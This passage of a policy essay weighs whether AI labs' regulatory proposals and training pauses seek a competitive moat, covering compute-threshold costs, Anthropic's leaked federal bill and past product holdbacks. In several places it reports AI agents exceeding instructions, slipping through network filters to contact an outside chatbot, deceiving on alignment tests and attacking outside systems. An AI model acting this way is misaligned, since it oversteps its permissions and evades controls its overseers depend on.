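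A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, below the EU's threshold. A model with 400 billion parameters and the same training data takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's threshold but below California's. Meta released models of about these sizes in 2024.

Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, which roughly fits Nvidia's H100, announced in 2022. The chip completes 1.44 × 10^18 operations in an hour, so 10^25 FLOP takes about 6.9 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million. About 3,200 chips could do this in three months. The smaller of the two models above would cost about $9 million to train and the larger about $50 million.

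The last column of this table assumes that the price of computation halves every two years.

| Training computation | Where the figure appears | Cost now | Cost in four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | $14 million | $3.5 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | $139 million | $35 million |
| 10^27 FLOP | Roughly the leading models of 2026, by Sacks's estimate | $1.4 billion | $350 million |

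Newer chips lower the current cost by less than their extra speed suggests, because they also rent for more. Nvidia's B200 does a little over twice as much arithmetic per second as the H100. At an assumed $4 an hour, it would bring the cost of 10^25 FLOP to about $12 million, or roughly half that if the developer trained with less precise numbers. A chip shortage that doubled rental prices would double these costs. The estimates leave out salaries, data and failed experiments, so a company needs a good deal more than $14 million to build such a model.

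Still, a well-funded startup could spend $14 million on a training run, though most couldn't spend $139 million. If prices keep halving every two years, a company with a $14 million budget will be able to cross the 10^26 threshold in about six and a half years. The compliance cost won't necessarily fall with the price of chips. If complying costs $2 million, that is 1.4% of a $139 million training run but 14% of a $14 million one. A threshold that seems to bind only the largest companies when a legislature sets it can therefore become a barrier to small firms later, even if the law doesn't change.

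Cheaper chips don't push small companies over spending or revenue thresholds, as they can with compute thresholds. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million. Because a model had to meet both tests, cheaper computation would have removed models from the bill's coverage rather than bringing small companies under it.

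Altman told the Senate in 2023 that lawmakers might have to lower a threshold as algorithms improve. LawAI, a legal research institute, warned California's policymakers that a threshold could come to include models that no longer deserve attention while missing others that do. It thought lawmakers would have to update any threshold, but would probably leave out a mechanism for doing so unless someone championed it. Supporting one also helps a lab show good faith, since a lab that wanted a moat would have no reason to want the threshold raised later.

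People who fear AI have their own reasons to want a low threshold, so a low threshold alone is not a sign of a moat. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz examined an earlier model bill from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group with no models to sell. Its "medium-concern" category began at 10^24 FLOP, which costs about $1.4 million at the prices above.

### The August dispute over small competitors

Amodei made his most direct reply to the moat charge in August 2026. Baker, the investor who thought Amodei was sincere, had said on a podcast co-hosted by Sacks that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that Sacks repeated his charge of regulatory capture.

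Amodei answered on X that Anthropic tried "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies" and give smaller competitors an advantage. He pointed out that many of the rules he had supported exempted companies below a certain revenue or level of training spending, or covered only the most advanced models. He also wrote that the effect of regulation depended on its content, and he thought it was too simple to say either that all regulation leads to capture or that all regulation restrains corporate power.

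SB 53 supports his view, as does SB 1047, which Anthropic cautiously backed after lawmakers amended it. But an exemption only helps a small company against a large one while the company stays small, and Altman's similar promise in 2023 had the same problem. Even while the company is small, the exemption may not help much if hospitals and banks come to prefer models that have gone through the official process.

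Sacks replied that any agency would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted long queues for model approval, which would handicap the United States against China. This is a reasonable objection to an approval process, but it fits badly with his charge of capture. If only frontier models have to queue, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lose time while startups catch up. The queue would protect the large labs only if startups had to join it too. His charge therefore depends on where the threshold is and whether it stays there.

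Kahn sided with Amodei. He noted that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety and labour laws, and that the public is better off with those laws even though large chains probably find them easier to comply with. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist. But restaurants are cheap to open, and a city with thousands of them can lose a few to paperwork with little effect. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so losing one possible competitor would matter much more.

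### The leaked draft of October

Two months later, on Friday, October 16, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which gave critics a text to compare with Amodei's claim. Gold (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the company, long seen as the safety-promoting lab, now "found itself on the defensive".

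The draft treated models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. This is the EU's threshold, and a tenth of the one in the state laws. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check the developers' models and practices. A lab could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The evaluator would have to report any imminent risk to the department within 72 hours.

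*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government could block a model only in narrow circumstances. The risk had to be foreseeable and imminent, involve either more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for an order, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

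The draft would also have preempted state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not child safety or civil rights laws. It would have overridden SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). In June, Anthropic had told Congress not to block state AI rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, as *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reported. The argument in October was largely about whether this draft was rigorous enough to justify preempting state laws.

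#### Sacks's objection

Sacks objected the next day that the draft covered too many companies. He wrote that some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but that as written it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He repeated the objection on November 30, after Amodei's second essay on pacing. He put the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the draft's threshold, and argued that richer companies could absorb compliance costs more easily (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

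The arithmetic supports Sacks, because a threshold that a company can cross for about $14 million, and perhaps for $3.5 million in four years, is too low to single out frontier companies. "Most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration, since most startups adapt or rent other companies' models instead of training large ones from scratch. But the threshold alone would cover some companies with a tiny fraction of Anthropic's revenue, which was running at about $65 billion a year in August, according to Kahn. Adding a revenue test like California's would have answered most of Sacks's objection.

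In August Sacks had rejected any regulatory agency for AI, but in October he also conceded that some binding rules might be reasonable if they covered only the real frontier. If he meant it, raising the threshold would have required Anthropic to give up very little and could have won over its best-known critic, or at least shown whether the threshold was his real objection.

#### The safety advocates' objections

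People who wanted strict rules were angrier than Sacks was. They considered the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

One complaint was that Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would set standards and licences for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected the evaluators to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The draft would never have allowed the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. With the state laws gone, only Congress could have made the rules stricter.

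Critics also thought the draft would make dangerous models harder to stop. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluator. It would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public, but, as Calvin pointed out, the draft didn't require it to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The draft would also bar state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so Calvin thought it would probably make blocking a model harder than under existing law.

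Hashim acknowledged that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in a few places, including its rules on company security and its handling of AI systems that do AI research. He didn't think these improvements made up for the rest.

#### Anthropic's first answer

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded within days. He explained that some congressional offices had wanted to see the company's June framework as a bill, and that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic wanted in law. He called the preemption language "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. The damage thresholds came from California law, but he accepted that it was probably time to revisit them.

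He defended the role of the courts because the power to halt a model is substantial and a government could abuse it. He compared this to how American officials ask a court for urgent orders when a workplace is dangerous. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that frontier AI could cause irreversible harm, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it later. He added that workplace safety law already works somewhat like this, because officials can get a temporary order without notifying the company first.

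Mowshowitz's suggestion would also address much of Cimino's concern. To protect the public in an emergency, an official could block a model immediately, but would have to justify the order to a judge within days, which would give the developer a hearing.

### What the draft suggests about motive

The low compute threshold is the feature that best supports the suspicion of a moat, especially since Anthropic had supported state laws with higher thresholds. It would impose costs on smaller developers whom those laws spare.

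The weak rules for evaluators, by contrast, are evidence against the suspicion of a moat. If Bullock was right that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and easiest audits, a startup could comply for relatively little. A company that wanted to use audits to exclude competitors would have asked for expensive ones, from a short list of evaluators that already worked with the leading labs. It would also have needed a regulator with strong power to block competitors, but this draft would have required the Commerce Department to win a court case before it could stop anyone, including the smallest startup.

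Preemption is ambiguous evidence of a moat, though it is often cited as a sign of one. A startup with one lawyer probably gains even more than Anthropic does from a single national rule. The FRONTIER Act would preempt much the same state laws, and no lab wrote it. But preemption does suggest regulatory capture when it replaces strong state rules with a weak federal one, because every regulated company then benefits at the public's expense. Axios noted that all three lab heads who published schemes in the summer wanted national rules rather than a patchwork of state ones.

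So the draft looks more like self-protection than an attempt to build a moat. Hashim thought it was clearly written by a company that "a capricious executive branch" had targeted. The Trump administration had temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June, and The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported that the company was fighting the Pentagon in court for labelling it a supply chain risk. A company with that history has good reason to want a judge between itself and the government. But that is still a private interest, and the draft served it by weakening the safety powers Amodei was asking for in public.

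In general, a revenue or spending test that keeps pace with the industry is good evidence that the proposing lab isn't seeking a moat. A fixed compute threshold far below the frontier is evidence that it is, and that evidence is much stronger if crossing the threshold means waiting for permission. Duties the lab already performs are weak evidence of seeking a moat, because a sincere lab would also start with the practices it knows.

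### Amodei's account in December

Amodei gave his account of the draft on December 7, in a long post replying to a critic of Anthropic's record. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) ("Anthropic CEO Amodei will personally push for US AI guardrails and wants federal rules to be a minimum standard") published the post in full in Chinese. He said he had not read the text, but had told his team to go ahead because he wanted to show Congress that Anthropic was serious about its June framework. He took responsibility for two mistakes: the team had packaged the language so that it looked like a complete bill, and the preemption in it was too broad. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) summarised his account as saying that the team had gone beyond its intended task.

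He said he hadn't read it because Anthropic wasn't making a serious attempt to pass it. If it had been, he said, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington. He had put similar effort into SB 1047 in 2024, working on the bill for hours a day over several weeks while running a company of 500 people. He wrote several alternative structures for the bill and most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments, and later called the governor to repeat the company's position.

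It is believable that Amodei hadn't read the draft, since chief executives don't read everything their staff send to Congress, but that isn't very reassuring. Legislators who received the draft couldn't have known he hadn't read it, and they could have copied its preemption clause into a bill. Cimino had defended several parts of the draft in October, so it was more than a junior employee's error.

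Amodei also claimed that Anthropic advocates the same positions in private as it publishes. The draft is a counterexample, since he admitted that its preemption was too broad. Cimino had also promised to bring that language closer to the framework's intent. The mistake favoured the company, though an honest drafting error could have either helped or hurt it. This is only one document, but outsiders saw it only because someone leaked it.

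He still defended court review. He argued that having to justify decisions to a court tends to make an agency more rigorous, whereas an agency with arbitrary power to block models never has to develop a disciplined process and may end up approving more of them, even though its power sounds stricter. That may well be true of agencies that make many decisions over many years. The argument is weaker in an emergency, when a single late decision could be a catastrophe, and it doesn't explain why the draft told the court to consider the harm on only one side.

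He committed Anthropic to supporting the principles of his November essay and judging state and federal bills by how well they match them. Critics can check whether it does so when it next supports or tries to amend a bill.

### Who should hold the pen

Some critics object to a lab writing the rules at all, however good the draft. Karpf believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he says, but still thinks it is a mistake to let the AI industry shape its own regulation, "even if we grant the good intentions of its leaders". He described Amodei's September plan as a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic, and that Anthropic would revise whenever they got in its way.

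As one example, he argues that an evaluator with a desk at Anthropic and a fifth of an Anthropic salary will eventually apply for a job there, while one who earns the full salary will probably depend on the same funders as the company. He compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. The draft that leaked a month later was close to what he had feared, because its evaluators were paid by the labs and certified themselves.

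Timothy Noah took a similar position a day before Karpf, in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (2026). He called Trump a fool for saying that AI needed no regulation, but didn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf cites Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, for the view that the commission could already be much more aggressive with AI companies. An advantage of enforcing existing law is that no lab would get to draft it.

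There is some evidence that labs write most carefully about what they want most. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal for federal rules specified preemption far more fully than thresholds, measurement methods or the institutions that would assess models, leaving policymakers to develop most of those themselves. This may be partly because preemption is easier to write than a method for measuring danger. But preemption was also where Anthropic's draft went furthest beyond the company's published position, and the same kind of error by two labs is harder to attribute to chance.

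Amodei answers that labs know things other people don't. Anthropic has trained and released many models, and he thinks this helps it see how a bill would work in practice and what perverse incentives it might create. He asked critics not to dismiss its views automatically as self-interest. He had read public choice economics, which studies how interest groups influence government, before concluding that regulatory capture was real in some industries but that critics mostly misapplied the idea to AI.

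The Patriot Post unintentionally supports him on expertise. It opposes Amodei's plan because it doubts that an agency could set sensible standards for systems that even their developers barely understand. If that is right, an agency that refused to listen to the labs would do even worse. But a lab can give evidence without writing the law. For example, it can tell legislators that a test doesn't work and leave them to decide who may sue the lab.

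In his history of California's bills, he says he thought SB 1047 would almost certainly fail unless at least one large AI company was willing to be neutral on it, and that the legislator who wrote SB 53 had to weaken it for the same reason. Anthropic had earlier drafted a stronger version of SB 53, which became one of the sources for the final law. If this is accurate, labs can limit a law even when they are kept out of the drafting, because legislators already know what the companies will tolerate. It also means that a lab's draft can be stronger than the law legislators pass.

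The FRONTIER Act shows that legislators can write a serious bill of their own. The legislators' first draft, in June, proposed to preempt state laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). LawAI called it the best attempt so far at a federal framework but wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers before Congress passed it. Critics found much the same faults in Anthropic's draft, but the legislators, unlike Anthropic, published theirs and had no product to sell.

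Amodei is no longer sure that Anthropic should draft bills. He suggested that it might instead offer a looser framework that members of Congress could use to write their own. Karpf would probably still object, since the ideas would come from the same company. A lab that pauses could go further by endorsing a bill that legislators have already written and publishing every amendment it requests. Critics could then compare those requests with the lab's public statements without relying on a leak.

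## Whether a pause without demands escapes suspicion

A lab that asks for no law gives its critics no draft law to criticize, and Sacks assumed in his September advice that such a lab would be easier to believe. Companies have held back AI products several times since 2019, and people doubted most of them, whether or not they were asking for legislation. Critics of the companies that didn't ask for legislation mostly complained of hype and secrecy, or questioned why a private company should be making the decision at all.

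### GPT-2 and the charge of hype

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on February 14, 2019. The model could continue a prompt in coherent prose for a page or more. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it feared people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It published a paper and a version less than a tenth the size, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

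OpenAI asked for very little. It wanted AI researchers to discuss when to publish such work, and it thought governments should consider doing more to monitor AI's effects on society. In a footnote, it suggested that politicians might consider penalties for misuse, which would have fallen on users. Nothing in the announcement would have restricted another developer. OpenAI acknowledged that others could reproduce and publish the model, and it wasn't sure its own decision was right.

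Critics objected anyway. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping the model and spreading fear. The decision also "rankled many in the AI community", according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, because other researchers could not replicate the results without the code and training details.

That obstacle didn't last. In August two graduate students at Brown University, neither with a background in language modelling, replicated GPT-2, and OpenAI knew of five groups that had replicated the complete model. Withholding a model does little good if students can rebuild it within months. The replications are therefore evidence that the precaution was weak, but they don't show that the worry behind it was fake.

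OpenAI meanwhile released larger and larger versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman and 14 co-authors, 2019) explained that this staged release left time to study the risks and benefits at each size. OpenAI acknowledged that others had released larger models before its full model came out in November.

Some developers followed OpenAI's example without any rule requiring it. OpenAI reported six months after the announcement that Hugging Face had decided not to release the large GPT-2 model, and that GROVER's developers had kept back the large versions of their own, similar model. This modestly supports the idea that a lab can lead by example. But none of these groups gave up much revenue, so their restraint is weak evidence about whether a competitor would follow a lab that stopped training a product worth billions.

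In February 2019, OpenAI was still a nonprofit with nothing to sell, so there was little basis for suspecting that it wanted a moat. Its lack of a business may explain why it wasn't accused of this just as well as its lack of demands does.

### Claude Mythos Preview and who got access

Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who helped write the GPT-2 announcement, later co-founded Anthropic. On April 7, 2026, seven years after that announcement, Anthropic made a similar decision when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to the partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software.

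The evidence of danger was much better this time. Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Software makers could confirm these flaws once they received the reports, whereas in 2019 nobody could confirm a flood of machine-written propaganda that had not happened yet. This may be partly why Willison, an independent developer, accepted the restriction. Altman called it fear-based marketing, but he headed a competing lab and had his own reason to play the model down.

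Anthropic's stated reason was that the software industry needed time to prepare. It does not appear to have asked for rules on other labs in the announcement. It gave up general sales of its best model, but Amazon's cloud business offered the model to selected customers the same day, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). Anthropic did not plan to make this version generally available, but it released a safer version in June, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

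A suspicious reader could still find a commercial advantage in the arrangement, because a lab can give incumbents an advantage without asking for legislation. The partners that WaveSpeed lists include Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase, which could use the model to repair their software while most startups waited. That is a reasonable way to protect the most people quickly, since so many depend on those companies' products, but it also favours large firms.

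The announcement also had political effects that Anthropic had not requested. Axios reported that the news about Mythos prompted the Trump administration to become a gatekeeper for the industry, and by August officials were developing a process to evaluate models before release. Anthropic's competitors faced more government attention as a result. A determined critic could call the original disclosure a disguised request for regulation, and Anthropic could hardly disprove that by pointing out that it had asked for nothing.

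### OpenAI's September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026 OpenAI stopped training its latest models, after it disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions while searching US government websites. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). That condition depended on OpenAI's own work, not on Congress or its competitors, so the pause came close to what Sacks had told the labs to do two weeks earlier.

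The experts consulted for BFM.ru's *OpenAI заявила о паузе в гонке ИИ, но эксперты ей не поверили* ("OpenAI announced a pause in the AI race, but experts did not believe it", 2026) doubted that OpenAI would give its competitors time to catch up. They thought publicity might be part of the reason for the announcement.

A Beijing News commentator took the danger more seriously but still suspected a moat. 罗 (2026), in *OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后* ("Behind OpenAI's call to 'hit the brakes'"), described a September 20 incident in which an agent assigned to identify the author of a blog post found a gap in the network filters and used it to question a chatbot on the open internet. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, but confused staff took two and a half hours to stop the run. 罗 concluded that the accidents were real and the brakes necessary, but argued that complicated rules and checkpoints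 would burden latecomers more than leaders.

The pause announcement itself did not call for such rules. 罗 relied on OpenAI's other statements and actions, including its public support since early September for mandatory national regulation with testing standards. Even if a company leaves a demand out of one announcement, readers will remember that it made the demand elsewhere.

OpenAI's largest sacrifice didn't remove the suspicion either. 罗 reports that Altman had decided not to take the company public in 2026 because so much safety work remained. Karpf had criticised Anthropic for not doing this. 罗 called the decision rare in the history of business, but thought it looked different given that the leading companies were the ones proposing to slow down.

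Within days of the pause, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done badly on alignment tests (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond its instructions when pursuing a task. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that people had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help.

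Because of the decision, OpenAI lost a flagship product just before its annual developer event, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. OpenAI planned to build later versions on the same base model, so it lost time and sales but kept most of the value of its training spending. As with the training pause, OpenAI did not pair the decision with a demand for rules on its competitors.

Jackson expected people to say that OpenAI was only trying to excite investors and the public. He replied that many people working on AI plainly believed in the danger, and that OpenAI would have noticed investors reacting badly to talk of safety problems. A simpler commercial explanation is that the model was defective and would have sold badly, as Sacks had argued about unpredictable models in general. The available accounts don't show whether OpenAI acted for this reason or out of concern for safety,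 and it could easily have had both motives.

Jackson had a different objection. He gave OpenAI credit for the decision but found it "incredibly worrying that OpenAI is the one making this call". Its competitors might not be as careful, and outsiders had to take its word that it would fix the model safely. The UK's AI Security Institute had just reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson wanted governments to be able to decide whether a model was safe enough to release.

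He was therefore criticising the arrangement that Sacks recommended. One reader replied under the article that OpenAI had made the model, so only OpenAI could decide not to release it. A lab that asks for a regulator risks being suspected of wanting a moat, but if it doesn't ask, people like Jackson will object that a private company is making a public decision.

### The facial recognition decisions of 2020

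Three companies held back facial recognition technology within four days in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. IBM told Congress it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition software. Two days later Amazon suspended police use of its product, Rekognition, for a year. The next day Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said his company had not been selling the technology to police and would not sell it to them until there was a national law, according to Michigan Public (2020).

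The three companies made very different sacrifices and asked for different things. IBM left a market and called for a national discussion of whether police should use the technology at all. Amazon gave up a year of sales to one group of customers and supported federal regulation, hoping that a year would give Congress enough time. Microsoft gave up only sales it might have made later, and it made those sales conditional on a law.

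Civil liberties groups had campaigned against police use of facial recognition for years, and their responses ranged from relief to contempt. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had revealed two years earlier that Amazon was selling Rekognition to police. "It took two years for Amazon to get to this point", said Nicole Ozer of its Northern California branch, though she was glad it had (ACLU, 2020). She thought Amazon was asking for too little. Axios' *Amazon to halt police use of its facial recognition technology* (2020) reported that she wanted the company to stop police use until the dangers had been dealt with and to press Congress and the states to do the same.

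*Advocacy groups call Amazon's 1-year ban on police use of facial recognition* (Thorbecke, 2020) reports that Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that wanted Congress to ban government use of the technology, called Amazon's ban "nothing more than a public relations stunt". Evan Greer, who spoke for the group, also suspected that Amazon wanted regulation because its own lawyers could help write it. People raised the same suspicion of regulatory capture about Anthropic's draft bill six years later.

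IBM and Microsoft both drew criticism. Eva Blum-Dumontet of Privacy International told the BBC that IBM's call for a national discussion was cynical, because the company had spent years selling surveillance systems to police. The ACLU's Matt Cagle told Microsoft to stop promoting state laws that he thought would legitimise police use of facial recognition. Washington State had passed one that March, sponsored by a state senator who worked for Microsoft.

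Other critics mainly wanted details. Courthouse News carried a report that Amazon would not say whether its ban covered federal law enforcement. Access Now's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition* (2020) called for the company to set up a human rights team. In *Rep Gomez Letter to Jeff Bezos*, Representative Jimmy Gomez (2020) quoted Amazon's offer to help with legislation and used it to ask again questions that he said the company had mostly ignored for nearly two years. Amazon's request for a law gave him an opening to demand information, which a company that paused without commenting on legislation might have avoided.

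Hardly anyone accused the three companies of trying to shut out other sellers, probably because the law they discussed would have bound the buyers. The Democrats' police reform bill would have limited how federal officers used facial recognition and banned its use with body cameras. Like Amazon, a small vendor would have lost some customers, but it would not have needed a licence or an expensive audit. Competitors also stood to gain while Congress deliberated. Clearview AI, which sold face searches to police, said it would keep selling to them.

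Congress never passed such a law, and in 2021 Amazon extended its ban indefinitely. The extension counts against at least the strongest version of the suspicion, that the ban was only a stunt, because a company looking for good publicity in June 2020 had much less reason to continue a year later. But nobody could have known in 2020 that Amazon would extend the ban.

### A request with nothing held back

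Anthropic's statement of June 4, 2026 is the opposite of a silent pause, because the company made proposals about pausing but did not stop or delay anything itself. Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who heads the company's research institute, wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development while alignment research and society caught up. They proposed that the leading labs find a way to check that the others had stopped, and admitted that this would be difficult because a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo.

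The statement asked for the option to pause, but some readers took it as a call for a pause, as in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). Two analysts quoted there questioned the company's motives. Rob Enderle thought Anthropic was "hyping its capabilities to investors" and suggesting that its technology needed huge funding to manage safely. Holger Mueller wondered whether the company wanted time to catch up or to "simply retain its lead", since a freeze would help it keep its strong position among business customers. He still thought AI needed some regulation soon.

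The timing supported both. Anthropic had recently raised $65 billion at a valuation close to $1 trillion and filed its plans to go public that same week. Potarazu (2026), in *Anthropic wants to hit the brakes while stepping on the accelerator*, accepted that a company could believe in both the promise and the danger of its technology, but thought scepticism was inevitable when the company profited from speed while advocating caution.

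The analysts' two explanations don't fit together very well. Enderle's is that Anthropic wanted investors to expect rapid progress, which a real freeze would have stopped, while Mueller's is that it wanted the freeze. A company might hope to get the publicity without the freeze, but then the request wasn't an attempt to build a moat.

A day earlier, OpenAI had published its view that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must decide the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*. Less than four months later, OpenAI was deciding by itself whether to release GPT-6.1 Astra.

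### The cases side by side

| Case | What the company gave up | What it asked for at the time | Who doubted it, and on what ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-2, 2019 | Publication of the full model for nine months | Debate on publishing, and government monitoring | Researchers: hype, and no way to replicate the results |
| IBM, June 2020 | General-purpose facial recognition | A national discussion of police use | Privacy International: cynical, given its past sales |
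| Amazon, June 2020 | Police sales for a year, later extended | Federal regulation | Fight for the Future: publicity, and a hand in writing the law. ACLU: too late and too limited |
| Microsoft, June 2020 | Future police sales | A national law before it would sell | ACLU: its preferred laws would legitimise police use |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview, April 2026 | General sales of its best model for about two months | Time for software makers to prepare | Altman, a competitor: fear-based marketing |
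| Anthropic, June 2026 | Nothing | A verifiable option for all leading labs to slow or pause | Analysts: marketing to investors, or keeping its lead |
| OpenAI, training pause, September 2026 | Training of its latest models until it had more safeguards | Nothing new, but it already backed national rules | Russian experts: publicity. 罗: a moat |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | A planned flagship release | Nothing new, but it already backed national rules | Jackson: a private firm should not decide. He also expected claims of hype |

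People suspected companies of seeking publicity whether or not the companies had asked for a law, so leaving out the demand does not prevent that charge. The charge that a company wants a moat is more closely tied to requests for rules. It arose when a leading AI company wanted its competitors to slow down or meet new requirements, for example after Altman asked the Senate for licensing in 2023. It barely arose in 2020, when the companies wanted a law about what police could do. This suspicion probably depends most on whom the rule would bind.

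A lab that pauses without demanding rules may therefore avoid the suspicion that it wants a moat but still be accused of hype. That accusation could do more damage to its purpose, because someone who thinks a pause is hype doubts that the danger exists, while someone who suspects a moat can accept the danger and reject only the proposed remedy, as 罗 did. If a lab mainly wants people to take its warning seriously, it might do better to be suspected of wanting a moat, although a lab that needs votes in Congress might prefer to be accused of hype.

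### Two pauses in one summer

A closer comparison comes from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training after their models had attacked outside systems, and disclosed this about two weeks apart. OpenAI asked for almost nothing, whereas *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic called for "a lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" across the industry as soon as possible.

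OpenAI and Anthropic both made sacrifices. OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks. It estimated that its new monitoring would add about 20% to the cost of running the monitored models, and experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing needed to investigate the Hugging Face break-in had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April.

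OpenAI's pause got a fairly good reception. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, called it a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Her approval carries more weight because she voted to remove Altman in 2023. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, also thought the effort was legitimate, but suggested that OpenAI had another motive, since more of its researchers would leave without a pause. A lab that pauses to keep its staff is not acting purely out of caution, even though it isn't building a moat.

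PYMNTS noted in *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026) that, at about the same time, Mark Zuckerberg was arguing that the real danger was the concentration of AI in a few companies. On September 3, about two weeks after announcing its pause, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the model whose hacking skills had helped prompt the pause. Axios used the company's slogan in its headline, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI had added safety testing and limited the strongest hacking capabilities to trusted testers, but the launch strengthened the argument that the pause was advance publicity.

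Anthropic's request for coordination did not obviously make the response to its pause worse. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, called the two pauses together "a good first step", but wanted predictable, verifiable pacing across all the leading labs, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". This was close to what Anthropic had asked for. Nolan pointed out that both companies were preparing to sell shares and seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety.

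Unlike the other comparisons, this one holds the year, the industry and roughly the type of incident constant. But it covers only two companies, and few people commented on Anthropic's pause. Anthropic's request was also mild. "Coordinated pacing" could mean an agreement among the labs, and Anthropic did not ask for licences or name a threshold. A demand for binding rules might have been received much worse.

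Anthropic's pause was also nearly silent. In mid-August the company said publicly that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, and Axios wrote that the labs had switched roles, with OpenAI now the more cautious one. Anthropic may already have been holding back some training by then, since its pause followed incidents reported in late July and lasted several weeks. If so, it got no credit for the pause at the time, and observers thought it was refusing to slow down.

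### What a fair comparison would need

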